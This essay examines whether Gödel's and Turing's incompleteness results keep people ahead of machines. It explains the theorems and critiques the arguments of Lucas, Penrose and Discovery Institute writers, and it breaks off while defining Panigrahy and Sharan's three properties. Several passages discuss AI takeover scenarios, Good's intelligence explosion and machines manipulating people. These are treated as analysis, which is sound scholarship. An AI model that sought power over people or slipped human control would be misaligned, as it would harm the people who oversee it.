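# Would Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit the power of machines over people?

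## What do the incompleteness theorems say, and which machines do they cover?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They concern what follows from a fixed set of axioms by fixed rules. In the 1920s, mathematicians led by David Hilbert hoped to find axioms for mathematics that would settle every question and never produce a contradiction. Gödel showed that this hope fails even for the arithmetic of whole numbers, whatever axioms one writes down. Five years later, the English mathematician Alan Turing used a related argument to show that, for certain classes of yes-or-no questions, no single machine can correctly answer every question in the class.

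Because computers follow rules, both results are often used in arguments about artificial intelligence. One such argument, called the Gödel-based reassurance here, is that if every machine has truths it cannot establish, people will always keep some practical advantage over machines. Judging this argument requires a fairly exact understanding of what Gödel and Turing proved, because popular accounts tend to leave out the conditions.

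### Systems, proofs and truth

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of inference, such that a program can check any proof in it. A proof is a finite list of formulas ending with the theorem, in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Batzoglou (2021), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a seven-line proof in this system that 1 + 1 = 2.

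A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or the negation. (An inconsistent system proves everything, so it is complete in a worthless way.)

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds for the ordinary whole numbers, whether or not any system proves it. For example, the equation x² + y² = 3 has no whole-number solutions, and this would be true even if nobody had ever written down an axiom.

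The first theorem is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some sentences of its language can be neither proved nor disproved in the system. This is the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, which includes J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement. The second theorem, which requires the system to have slightly more arithmetic, is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

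The theorems require that a program can list the axioms. This condition is looser than the "finite set of rules, or axioms" described in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026). Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but the theorems still apply to it because a program can recognise each one. Without any such condition, the first theorem would be false. Batzoglou describes a method that goes through all sentences in a fixed order and adds as a new axiom any sentence that the axioms so far neither prove nor disprove. The resulting system is consistent and complete, but no program could list its axioms, so nobody could use it.

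The first theorem requires only a little arithmetic. Seven simple axioms for addition and multiplication, which logicians call Robinson arithmetic, are enough. The theorem still does not cover some serious mathematical theories. Arithmetic with addition alone is complete, and so is elementary Euclidean geometry, as Alfred Tarski showed. A program can settle every question that can be stated in the language of either theory.

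### How a sentence can be about its own proof

Take a formal system F that meets the conditions. Gödel's construction then runs as follows.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number, so that one can pass mechanically from the text to the number and back. Computers store all text as digits, so the idea is less startling now than it was in 1931.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it becomes a calculation on code numbers, and F has enough arithmetic to carry that calculation out. "The formula with code y has a proof" becomes "there is a number x that codes a proof of the formula with code y", which is a statement about numbers. For any particular x and y, F can verify whether x is such a code.
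3. Consider a formula B with a blank for a number n: "take the formula with code n, put n into its blank, and the resulting sentence has no proof in F". Filling in blanks is mechanical too, so B is also a statement of arithmetic.
4. B has a code number of its own, b. Put b into the blank of B and call the result G. Now G concerns the sentence that one gets by putting b into the blank of the formula with code b, and that sentence is G.

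So F proves that G holds if and only if G has no proof in F. Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have a code number that F could verify, so F would also prove that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

F does not prove the negation of G either, though proving this requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Rosser constructed a modified sentence for which consistency is enough. G is called the Gödel sentence of F, and different systems have different Gödel sentences.

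F proves only that G has the same truth value as the claim that G is unprovable, which is weaker than having the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking literally the common description of G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable. Written out in full, G is an enormously complicated formula about numbers with no intuitive significance.

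The second theorem, that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, follows easily from the first. The argument just given, that G is unprovable if F is consistent, is simple enough to carry out inside F. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent F can do. John von Neumann heard Gödel mention the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and wrote to him in November with this corollary, but Gödel already had it. Mathematicians can often still prove that F is consistent by using methods that F lacks, since the theorem rules out only a proof within F.

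### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the run ever stops.

Suppose somebody offers a program H that solves it. Given the text of a program P and an input, H always outputs a correct "stops" or "runs forever". Write a new program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Now run D on the text of D. If H's output for this run is "stops", D loops; if it is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, and the same trick works against any candidate for H, so no program solves the halting problem. (Turing's own paper proved close relatives of this result. The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.)

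A form of Gödel's first theorem follows from the halting problem. If a complete formal system proved only truths about programs, one could learn whether a program P stops by listing the system's proofs until one showed that P stops or that it does not. Because the system is complete, one of these proofs would eventually turn up. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such system exists. Batzoglou gives a refinement, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that assumes only that the system is consistent.

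Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, is undecidable. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which is easy to find out.

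No program can always tell whether another program computes squares. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program A stops on input i. We would write a program T that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then squares T's own input. T computes squares if and only if A stops on i, so the checker's answer about T would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for functions other than squaring.

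Gödel's theorems, the undecidability of the halting problem and Rice's theorem all rest on the same self-referential method. Here, "incompleteness-style limit" means any limit proved this way.

### Unprovable, undecidable, intractable

The word "undecidable" is confusing because logicians use it both for single sentences that a system can neither prove nor disprove and for whole classes of questions. Here, "undecidable" refers only to classes of questions, and "unprovable" refers to the single sentences.

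A sentence is unprovable only relative to a particular system. The Gödel sentence G of a system F has no proof in F, but if G is added to F as an axiom, the new system proves it in one line. A less trivial way to prove G is to add the statement that F is consistent, since F already proves "if F is consistent, then G". The enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, which a still larger system can prove, and Batzoglou notes that this process can continue past every finite stage. Rachael Alvir, a logician at the University of Waterloo, told Wolchover that Gödel said in a footnote to his 1931 paper that his sentences are undecidable only relative to one system.

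A program can take this step as well as a logician can, since constructing G from F is mechanical. But the step is sound only if F is consistent, and some writers claim that people can always see that F is consistent where machines cannot.

The limit still matters, because even standard set theory, which suffices for all ordinary mathematics, leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that to prove those truths, mathematicians would have to go beyond the methods they now regard as unproblematic.

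Undecidability applies to a class of questions, not to any single question. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. But for any one program and input, either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

That makes undecidability a worst-case result. For any proposed solver H, the proof constructs a program on which H fails. There must be infinitely many such programs, because a programmer could fix a finite number of failures with a list of exceptions. The theorem does not show how often they turn up in practice, and H could still be right about every program that anyone ever writes for a purpose. Existing tools can prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish.

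Computer scientists call a question intractable if a program could settle it but would need an impractical amount of time. The halting problem can be an example when memory is finite. The halting theorem assumes unlimited storage, so strictly speaking it does not apply to a physical computer with a fixed memory. If such a computer gets no outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. One can therefore decide whether it stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. But a memory of one million bits has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so the wait could be longer than the lifetime of the stars.

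### What counts as a machine

Turing described an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. He argued that such a device can compute whatever any mechanical, step-by-step procedure can compute. This claim, Turing's thesis, is not a theorem, because it links an informal idea to a mathematical one. Gödel and Alonzo Church, however, separately arrived at definitions that turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. According to *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998), this thesis lets people read results about Turing machines as absolute limits on computing agents.

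"Machine" here means anything whose workings a computer program could carry out. That includes a computer running a language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text that generates new text piece by piece. The halting theorem covers any general method the model uses to decide whether programs halt. For some programs, the method will give a wrong answer or none, however large the model is and however long it runs. Random choices in the model's output do not remove this limit. If a randomised method was right more than half the time for every program, an ordinary program could work through the possible random choices until one answer had a majority. That would solve the halting problem, which the theorem rules out.

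Gödel's theorems apply less directly to a language model, because they are about formal systems. If a program accepts only statements that a proof checker has passed, those statements are theorems of a formal system, and Gödel's theorems apply to what the program accepts. A language model in ordinary use is not restricted in this way. It can assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in the next, guess, or adopt a new assumption because it looks useful. Suppose we treated everything the model would ever assert as axioms. If the axioms contradicted each other, every statement would follow from them, and the first theorem would not apply, because it is about consistent systems. If they were consistent and contained enough arithmetic, the theorem would apply, and some truths would not follow from them.

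Batzoglou comes close to this point in his closing discussion, which he presents as his personal position. He distinguishes choosing assumptions from deriving conclusions. The choice can be fallible, and no precise calculus describes it, but he sees no reason why a machine could not make it. He was writing in 2021 about mathematicians and machines in general, not about language models, but the distinction applies to them too. Being a program does not commit a machine to reasoning inside one fixed and consistent set of axioms.

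### Practical power

The Gödel-based reassurance is a conclusion about practical power drawn from limits of this kind, so practical power needs a definition too. It is the ability to bring about outcomes against human opposition, and it has four parts.

Strategy is choosing actions against opponents who are also choosing, as in war, bargaining or business. Persuasion is getting people to believe or do things by communicating with them, honestly or not. Engineering is designing and building things that work, such as software, drugs, weapons or factories. Control of resources is power over money, energy, computing hardware, land or labour, including the power to keep others from using them.

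An agent may be strong in one part and weak in another, but strength in one part often helps it gain strength in the others. An agent with money can hire engineers, and a persuasive agent can get people to hand over money. The definition includes opposition because many machines, such as power stations, already bring about large outcomes with everybody's consent, and nobody thinks of a power station as having power over the people it supplies.

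## Who argues that the theorems keep people ahead of machines?

Writers who use Gödel's or Turing's theorem against artificial intelligence draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that machines lack understanding, others that no machine can match everything human mathematicians can do, and a few that machines cannot gain power over people. If those few are right, there will be no takeover, in which humans lastingly lose control of society's main decisions and resources to AI systems. Only this last conclusion is about practical power. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who are most often associated with the argument, mostly address other questions.

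### Turing and Good expected machines to overtake people

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing granted that, because of Gödel's theorem, every machine will fail on some questions that a mathematician could answer. He countered that mathematicians make mistakes. He thought these mistakes were unavoidable if mathematicians were sometimes to find an entirely new method.

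Later in the same talk he supposed that thinking machines were possible. He said they would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines for fear of this. He evidently saw no conflict between the two parts of the talk.

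The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, took the same view in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also published two short papers against Lucas's use of Gödel, one in 1967 and another, "Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring", in 1969.

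Two old forecasts show that the people who first expected machines to overtake humanity had not overlooked the theorems, though the forecasts don't prove anything about the future.

### Minds that are not machines

The best-known argument that the theorems keep people ahead of machines began partly as a reply to Turing. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind.

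1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and a definite number of types of operation.
2. One can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true then corresponds to a theorem of a formal system.
3. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
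4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So there is something that a mind can do and this machine cannot, and the same goes for any other machine.

Lucas anticipated that someone might add the Gödel sentence to the machine as an axiom, and replied that the improved machine has a new one. Building in a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does not help either, because a finite rule still generates all the additions. He compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanical minds first proposes a specific machine, and Lucas then finds a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. His opponent may revise the machine as often as he likes, but every version has such a sentence.

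Lucas based his argument on Gödel's theorem, although Turing's would have been easier to prove and applies to machines more directly. Decades later, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) wrote that he chose Gödel's theorem because it also brings in truth, since a person can supposedly see that the sentence the machine cannot prove is true.

Lucas concluded that machines cannot match all of human mathematics, and therefore that minds are not machines. He did not conclude that people would remain superior to machines. Turing had called outdoing one machine a "petty triumph", since nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that one difference, however small, is enough to show they are not the same. He agreed that machines are superior in some respects, and he described the question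 they cannot answer as "rather niggling, even trivial".

Near the end of the paper, Lucas makes a larger concession. If somebody built a system of valves and relays so complicated that it got the Gödel question right, he would say that its builder had created a mind, and he would no longer call it a machine. The paper therefore offers little reassurance that people will stay ahead of what they build, because everything in it is compatible with an artificial device that outthinks everybody on Earth, as long as the device isn't called a machine.

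Other philosophers objected almost at once. C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), doubted that a "logical conjuring-trick" could settle such an issue. Many later critics have attacked the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true, since that requires knowing that the machine's system is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, it is impossible even in principle to build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. This would be an important result, but we would still not know which missing abilities matter in a contest.

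Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He wrote the second book partly to clear up misunderstandings of the first, according to Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*. He summarized the argument in a 2012 interview for the University of Oxford. If you trust the rules of a formal system never to prove that two equals three, you must also accept the system's Gödel sentence, which the rules cannot prove. Penrose infers from this that people do not work by rules when they understand mathematics.

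*Shadows of the Mind* makes the more guarded claim that human mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* algorithm to find out what is true. A sound algorithm never yields a falsehood. The claim allows that mathematicians' brains might run a sound algorithm that nobody could ever identify and verify. Penrose told his Oxford interviewer that he finds this unbelievable, because natural selection did not favour people who did sophisticated mathematics. It favoured understanding, which he thinks requires consciousness and depends on some physical process in the brain that no computer can reproduce.

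Penrose therefore concludes that computers lack understanding and cannot match all of human mathematics. Unlike philosophers who hold that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, he thinks it evolved because it does something useful, which a computer could not do. But like Lucas, he accepts that an artificial mind is possible. He said a scientist might some day build a conscious device out of inanimate materials, though it would not be a computer in today's sense of the word.

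### Penrose on machines taking control

The interviewer introduced the Oxford interview with armies of robots enslaving the human race, but Penrose then addressed whether a computer could replicate the human mind.

Penrose has rejected the idea that computers will soon be better at thinking than anybody alive. He argued against it, with examples from chess and mathematics, in a conference talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019). In *Roger Penrose’s singular mind* (2020), Thomas Fink asked him about the technological singularity, which Fink described as the moment when machines achieve artificial general intelligence. Fink reports that Penrose doubted it would ever come, since most of the predicted dates had already passed. Penrose's big concern about AI was instead "that people will believe machines actually understand things".

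His 2025 interviews seem similar, judging by machine-made summaries, which are a poor guide to his exact words. In one, apparently from February, he said that the greatest risk of AI is that people take machines to be conscious, according to TubeGraph. He added that the risk would be greater still if machines really were conscious. He also accepted that AI is, or will be, better than people at many tasks (TubeGraph's second summary puts this in the future). In November, according to *Roger Penrose の語る「意識と量子力学」* (2025), he repeated that "artificial cleverness" would be a better name for AI, because it follows rules without understanding them.

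Penrose's stated worry is that people will misjudge what machines are. He does not claim in these arguments that Gödel's theorem protects people from a takeover, though a reader may infer from his books that computers' never thinking as well as people do would rule out one way a takeover could happen. People who worry about extinction have still responded to him. The 90-minute Doom Debates podcast episode *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness* (2025) replies to him at length, but little more than a minute of it falls under the heading of his perspective on AI risk.

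### Are people better at the halting problem?

A group of writers at the Discovery Institute, an American think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, prefer to argue from Turing's theorem rather than Gödel's. They publish many of these arguments in the institute's online magazine, Mind Matters.

A contributor to Mind Matters (2021) argued that people are better than algorithms at judging whether programs halt. He admitted that people, like computers, cannot solve the halting problem, because he could set up a search for a solution to some unsolved problem and have no idea whether it would ever end. His evidence for people's advantage was that programmers routinely write very complex software in which halting matters, although it is hard to prove formally that even simple programs halt. This is weak evidence, because programmers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. They write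 code that they can follow and they test it, and even then it sometimes hangs.

Winston Ewert makes a more ambitious argument on the same basis in *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in a 2023 book. His argument concerns partial halting detectors, programs that correctly determine whether some programs, but not all, will halt. Ewert claims that people can get an accurate partial detector only by using a more powerful one. He argues that people rely on the halting detectors in their own minds when they build AI systems, so whatever they build must be weaker than they are. By the same reasoning, no AI system can build a better one, which rules out runaway self-improvement. He also infers that the human mind must ultimately come from an intelligence that is not computational at all.

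Ewert's argument depends on the claim about detectors, which is false at face value. Suppose a program runs any other program for a thousand steps, reports "stops" if the run has ended by then, and otherwise gives no verdict. This detector is never wrong, and changing the thousand to a million produces one that settles every case the old one settled and many more. A very simple program could make that change. Ewert may have a stricter measure of power in mind, since a theorem shows that no program can settle the halting problem for all programs much longer than itself. But that theorem limits only complete answers to one question, and only for programs that take in nothing from outside. AI systems take in data constantly, and Ewert needs the limit to cover human cognitive ability in general.

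He concludes much more than Lucas does, that AI will never match human cognitive ability in mathematics or anywhere else. That would make a takeover less likely, though he doesn't mention one in the excerpt. A machine that was weaker than people overall could still do them a good deal of harm.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Claims about what machines will never do are hard to test, and Eric Holloway, another author at the institute, deserves some credit for proposing a way to do it. In September 2024, in Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, he proposed using ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the computer scientist François Chollet. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no special knowledge. Holloway reported that people solved about 85% of them and the best algorithm only 30%, despite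 a million-dollar prize.

He connected this to the halting problem. He argued that solving a puzzle means deriving a new principle, so one can model the solver as a halting oracle, a hypothetical non-mechanical device that always determines correctly whether a program will stop. No algorithm can do this, so he concluded that people's consistent success "strongly suggests the human mind is non-algorithmic".

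In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. It has since verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of 52 cents per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in July 2026. These models are computer programs, and Turing proved that no program can contain a halting oracle, so doing well on the puzzles doesn't show that the solver has one.

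This could have been seen in 2024, before the scores came in. Each puzzle is a finite grid with a finite answer, and a program can answer any finite set of questions correctly, if necessary by looking up the answers in a stored list. Such a program would be useless on new puzzles, but not because of Turing's halting theorem. The theorem is a worst-case result about all programs, and the puzzles were difficult for the software of the time for other reasons.

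Holloway did write that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up. A defender could also cite ARC-AGI-3, a harder interactive set that ARC Prize released in March 2026. People can solve every environment in it, and the best AI system scored about half a percent at the release. By September, ARC Prize had recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions for comparing models. People were still ahead on that measure, but a gap that narrows this fast does not look like the effect of a theorem from 1936.

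### Who draws the conclusion about power?

Robert J. Marks, who directs the Discovery Institute's centre on artificial intelligence, comes closest to arguing this. His essay *Cannot Compute* (Salvo, spring 2023) uses the theory of computation to answer the fear that AI will take over the world. Computers can do only what is computable. By Rice's theorem, no program can tell in every case whether another program will at some time print the number 3. It is also impossible for a program to find the smallest size to which any given file can be compressed. Marks adds that human creativity, sentience and understanding are not computable either. He argues that writing better AI requires creativity, so AI cannot do it, and he concludes that superintelligence is a myth. He considers AI a tool that is dangerous only through some unintended contingency or in the hands of an evil person.

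In this essay, Marks lists tasks that mathematicians have proved to be uncomputable and human qualities that he believes to be uncomputable, but he does not connect the two lists. The tasks include the question about printing 3, which people cannot answer in every case either. No theorem covers the human qualities. For understanding, he relies on the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols, which has nothing to do with Turing's theorem. For creativity, he relies on a test that a program passes only if expert programmers cannot explain its performance. The Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a clever move when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, but Marks argues that the move was not creative because AlphaGo was only doing what its makers had trained it to do.

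The exceptions that Marks allows also make his argument much less reassuring. One of them is an unintended contingency, which is what most people who worry about a takeover have in mind, since hardly anybody expects a company to deliberately build a system that seizes power.

The press articles of 2026 make weaker claims than their headlines suggest. In September, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an article in the French science magazine Futura, presented the halting problem as a refutation of the singularity, by which it meant the idea that self-improving machines will eventually solve every problem. Turing's theorem does refute that idea. The article ends by denying that more computing power will produce an all-knowing mind, but a machine would not need to be all-knowing to win a war or corner a market.

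A few weeks later, The Indian Express asked in an editorial whether Gödel's theorems might limit superintelligence, and left the question open. It acknowledged that language models work by probability rather than formal logic, but argued that probability theory is itself a formal system. This doesn't answer the objection, because a model that uses probabilities to choose its next word isn't proving theorems of probability theory. The editorial also reports that a team at the University of Helsinki had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, analyse 16 of Gödel's workbooks in a couple of days, after scholars had struggled through them for years.

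Some authors are pessimistic about AI's prospects for other reasons. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), rely mainly on the mathematics of complex systems. Peter Denning, the subject of *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, disputes the assumption that intelligence can exist without a body.

### From a limit on proof to a limit on power

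No single author sets out the whole Gödel-based reassurance. Put together from the pieces above, it runs like this.

1. Everything a machine does, a computer program could do.
2. For every machine there is a truth that it cannot prove, or a question about programs that it cannot decide.
3. People can recognise that truth, or settle that question.
4. So people have an ability that no machine has.
5. **Because of this ability, people will always be able to prevail over machines in strategy, persuasion, engineering and the control of resources.**
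6. So machines cannot gain lasting power over people.

Premise 2 relies on the theorems. It is correct for the halting problem, but for Gödel's theorem one has to add that the machine reasons consistently within a formal system. Philosophers have argued over premise 3 since 1961.

The step from there to premise 4 is more questionable than it looks. Every machine misses some truth, but it doesn't follow that there is a truth all machines miss, since one machine may be able to prove another's Gödel sentence. This isn't a problem for Lucas, who only wanted to show that no particular machine is a mind. It matters for practical power, because people may have to deal with many machines at once, and a question one machine can't answer gives people little advantage if another machine can answer it.

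Premise 5 is the step from a limit on proof to a limit on power, and no theorem supports it. Lucas never needed it. Marks argues from creativity and self-improvement instead, but he asserts that creativity is uncomputable without proving it.

One could argue that machines' power over people is limited because machines lack understanding. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers answers Searle and others who deny that a program could be truly intelligent, however well it behaved. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. The danger depends on what a system does. If a program talks someone out of his savings, he loses the money even if the program doesn't know what money is.

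This means that we cannot directly infer a lack of power from a lack of understanding. But it does not fully answer Penrose, who thinks that understanding changes what people can do. His remarks on evolution could even be used to argue for premise 5. If an uncomputable kind of understanding greatly helped our ancestors survive, a machine without it might be at a practical disadvantage now. But there may be other ways to do what our ancestors did through understanding. Penrose himself accepts that machines without understanding can outdo people at many tasks, so for each task that matters to power, someone would have to show that such machines cannot outdo people at it. The only failures that follow from the theorems themselves are failures to prove certain sentences and to decide certain questions in every case.

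## Can a person know something that a machine cannot, and what is it worth?

The Gödel-based reassurance assumes that people can recognise the truth that a machine misses, or correctly answer the question about programs that it gets wrong. Neither Gödel nor Turing proved that people can do either. This premise needs a separate argument, and such arguments keep running into the same difficulty: a person can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true only if he already knows that the machine is consistent. In 2025, two computer scientists proved a version of the premise by including that knowledge in their assumptions. Their theorem shows that people can then answer a question that a particular machine cannot, which raises the issue of what answering it is worth.

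### Turing's reply

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the appeal to Gödel's theorem the mathematical objection. He imagined a machine that answers yes-or-no questions. An interrogator describes some machine to it and asks whether the described machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. If the described machine is related in a certain simple way to the one being questioned, the machine being questioned will answer wrongly or never answer.

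Turing's short reply was that logicians had established limits for any particular machine, but nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He did not think this settled the matter. A person can know that a machine's answer is wrong, and Turing thought the resulting feeling of superiority was genuine. But he didn't think it was worth much, because people often give wrong answers themselves, and because the "petty triumph" is over only one machine.

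In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland (2008) uses Turing's letters and lectures to show that his view went further than this. In about 1940 Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman that one can imagine different machines that allow different sets of proofs, and choose a better machine when the old one falls short. After the war he emphasised learning. A mathematician who is stuck looks for a new method, and a machine that could alter its own instructions might do the same. Once its instructions have changed, it is a different Turing machine with different limits. Copeland suggests that human minds could work this way too, with a mind equivalent to different Turing machines at different stages.

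Gödel noted that if a fixed plan governs all the changes, the whole series of machines amounts to one machine, and the theorem applies to it. Copeland guesses that Turing would have pointed to randomness, which he wanted in learning machines anyway, so that no fixed plan would govern the changes. This seems right, though random changes would not necessarily produce correct methods.

Gödel did not think that his theorem settled the question. In a 1972 note that Copeland quotes, he allowed that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might discover it by experience, although nobody could prove that it was equivalent. In a 1951 lecture, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed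 the first, but to conclude it he needed Hilbert's optimistic view that people can, in principle, settle every mathematical question. Turing found no proof of that view.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

A formal system F that meets Gödel's conditions proves "if F is consistent, then G", where G is its Gödel sentence. So a machine that produces the theorems of F can produce this conditional as easily as a person can. To conclude G itself, one has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his argument.

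People have good grounds for believing that some formal systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using methods from outside it, and Lucas cites his proof. But those methods have to be consistent too, and a programmer who accepts them can program a machine to use them.

The grounds are much weaker for a machine that is supposed to match a human mind. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that such a machine's program might be too complicated for anybody to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. That answer may be enough for an argument about what is possible in principle, but in a contest, a person has little advantage over computers if he needs one to find the only sentence on which he is ahead of them. In *Satan stultified*, a reply first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) granted Benacerraf that the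 argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

Lucas's main answer to Putnam is that the person need not establish the machine's consistency, because he can take his opponent's word for it. Somebody who claims that a certain machine is equivalent to a mind ought to be able to vouch for it. Lucas would ask him whether the machine will ever prove its Gödel sentence. If it will, it is inconsistent and will prove anything, which is quite unlike a mind. If it won't, there is at least one sentence it never proves, so it is consistent, and Lucas can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true.

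This is a clever way to corner a philosopher, but I think it undermines Lucas's case. G is true exactly when F has no proof of G, so an opponent who says that the machine will never affirm G has told Lucas that G is true. Lucas has not seen this for himself, and the opponent could tell a second machine the same thing. In a struggle over money or territory, people would also have nobody reliable to vouch for the other side's software.

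Penrose's later version of the argument, in *Shadows of the Mind*, relies on people's knowledge of themselves instead. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F together with the statement that I am F.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
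4. But on this supposition my reasoning is that of F′, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers thought the second step the most vulnerable, and argued that claiming to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction on its own. Mathematicians' record does not support Penrose either. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they hold to be unassailably true. McDermott found "unassailably" too vague. Mathematicians in 1885 would presumably have found it hard to tell that Kempe's proof did not meet that standard.

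Lucas was a little more modest about this in *This Gödel is killing me*, a rejoinder from 1976 (Lucas, 2003). When another critic argued that people are not entitled to assert their own consistency, he answered "Maybe not", though he rejected the critic's statistical reasons. He suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Perhaps we do, but assuming that we are consistent is different from seeing that we are, and a programmer can have a machine make the same assumption.

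### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas puts a person in the machine's position with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he stays consistent by not asserting it, the sentence is a truth that he cannot consistently assert. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, and so can a computer.

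The parallel is not exact, because Whiteley's sentence is in ordinary English and "consistently assert" is a looser notion than proof in a formal system. A defender of Lucas could add that Lucas sees that the sentence is true and merely can't say so. I agree, but I think this helps Whiteley, because it means that someone can be unable to assert a truth for reasons unrelated to his intelligence. The sentence gives us no reason to think that Whiteley could beat Lucas in an argument or a war.

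An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that has a halting oracle or a still more powerful one. Copeland points to a passage in the chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* on quantum theory and the brain, where Penrose admits that his argument works just as well against oracle machines as against ordinary ones. He called the conclusion "rather alarming". If the argument is good, people are not ordinary computers, computers with halting oracles, or computers with any more powerful oracle in the series. Penrose hoped that human understanding might be something that no machine of this kind matches, without being stronger than all of them. Even a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would miss a Gödel sentence of its own, so missing one is a poor sign of weakness.

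### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The best recent result avoids most of these problems because its claim is narrower. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can have a certain combination of three properties. They do not argue that people differ from machines in general, and they distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose.

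They define an AI system as anything that takes a question of some kind and either answers it or abstains by outputting "don't know". The system may make random choices. They define the three properties as follows.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it makes random choices, any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. Their grounds don't matter. They may have a proof, a long record of tests or a mistaken theory, so a trusted system need not be accurate.
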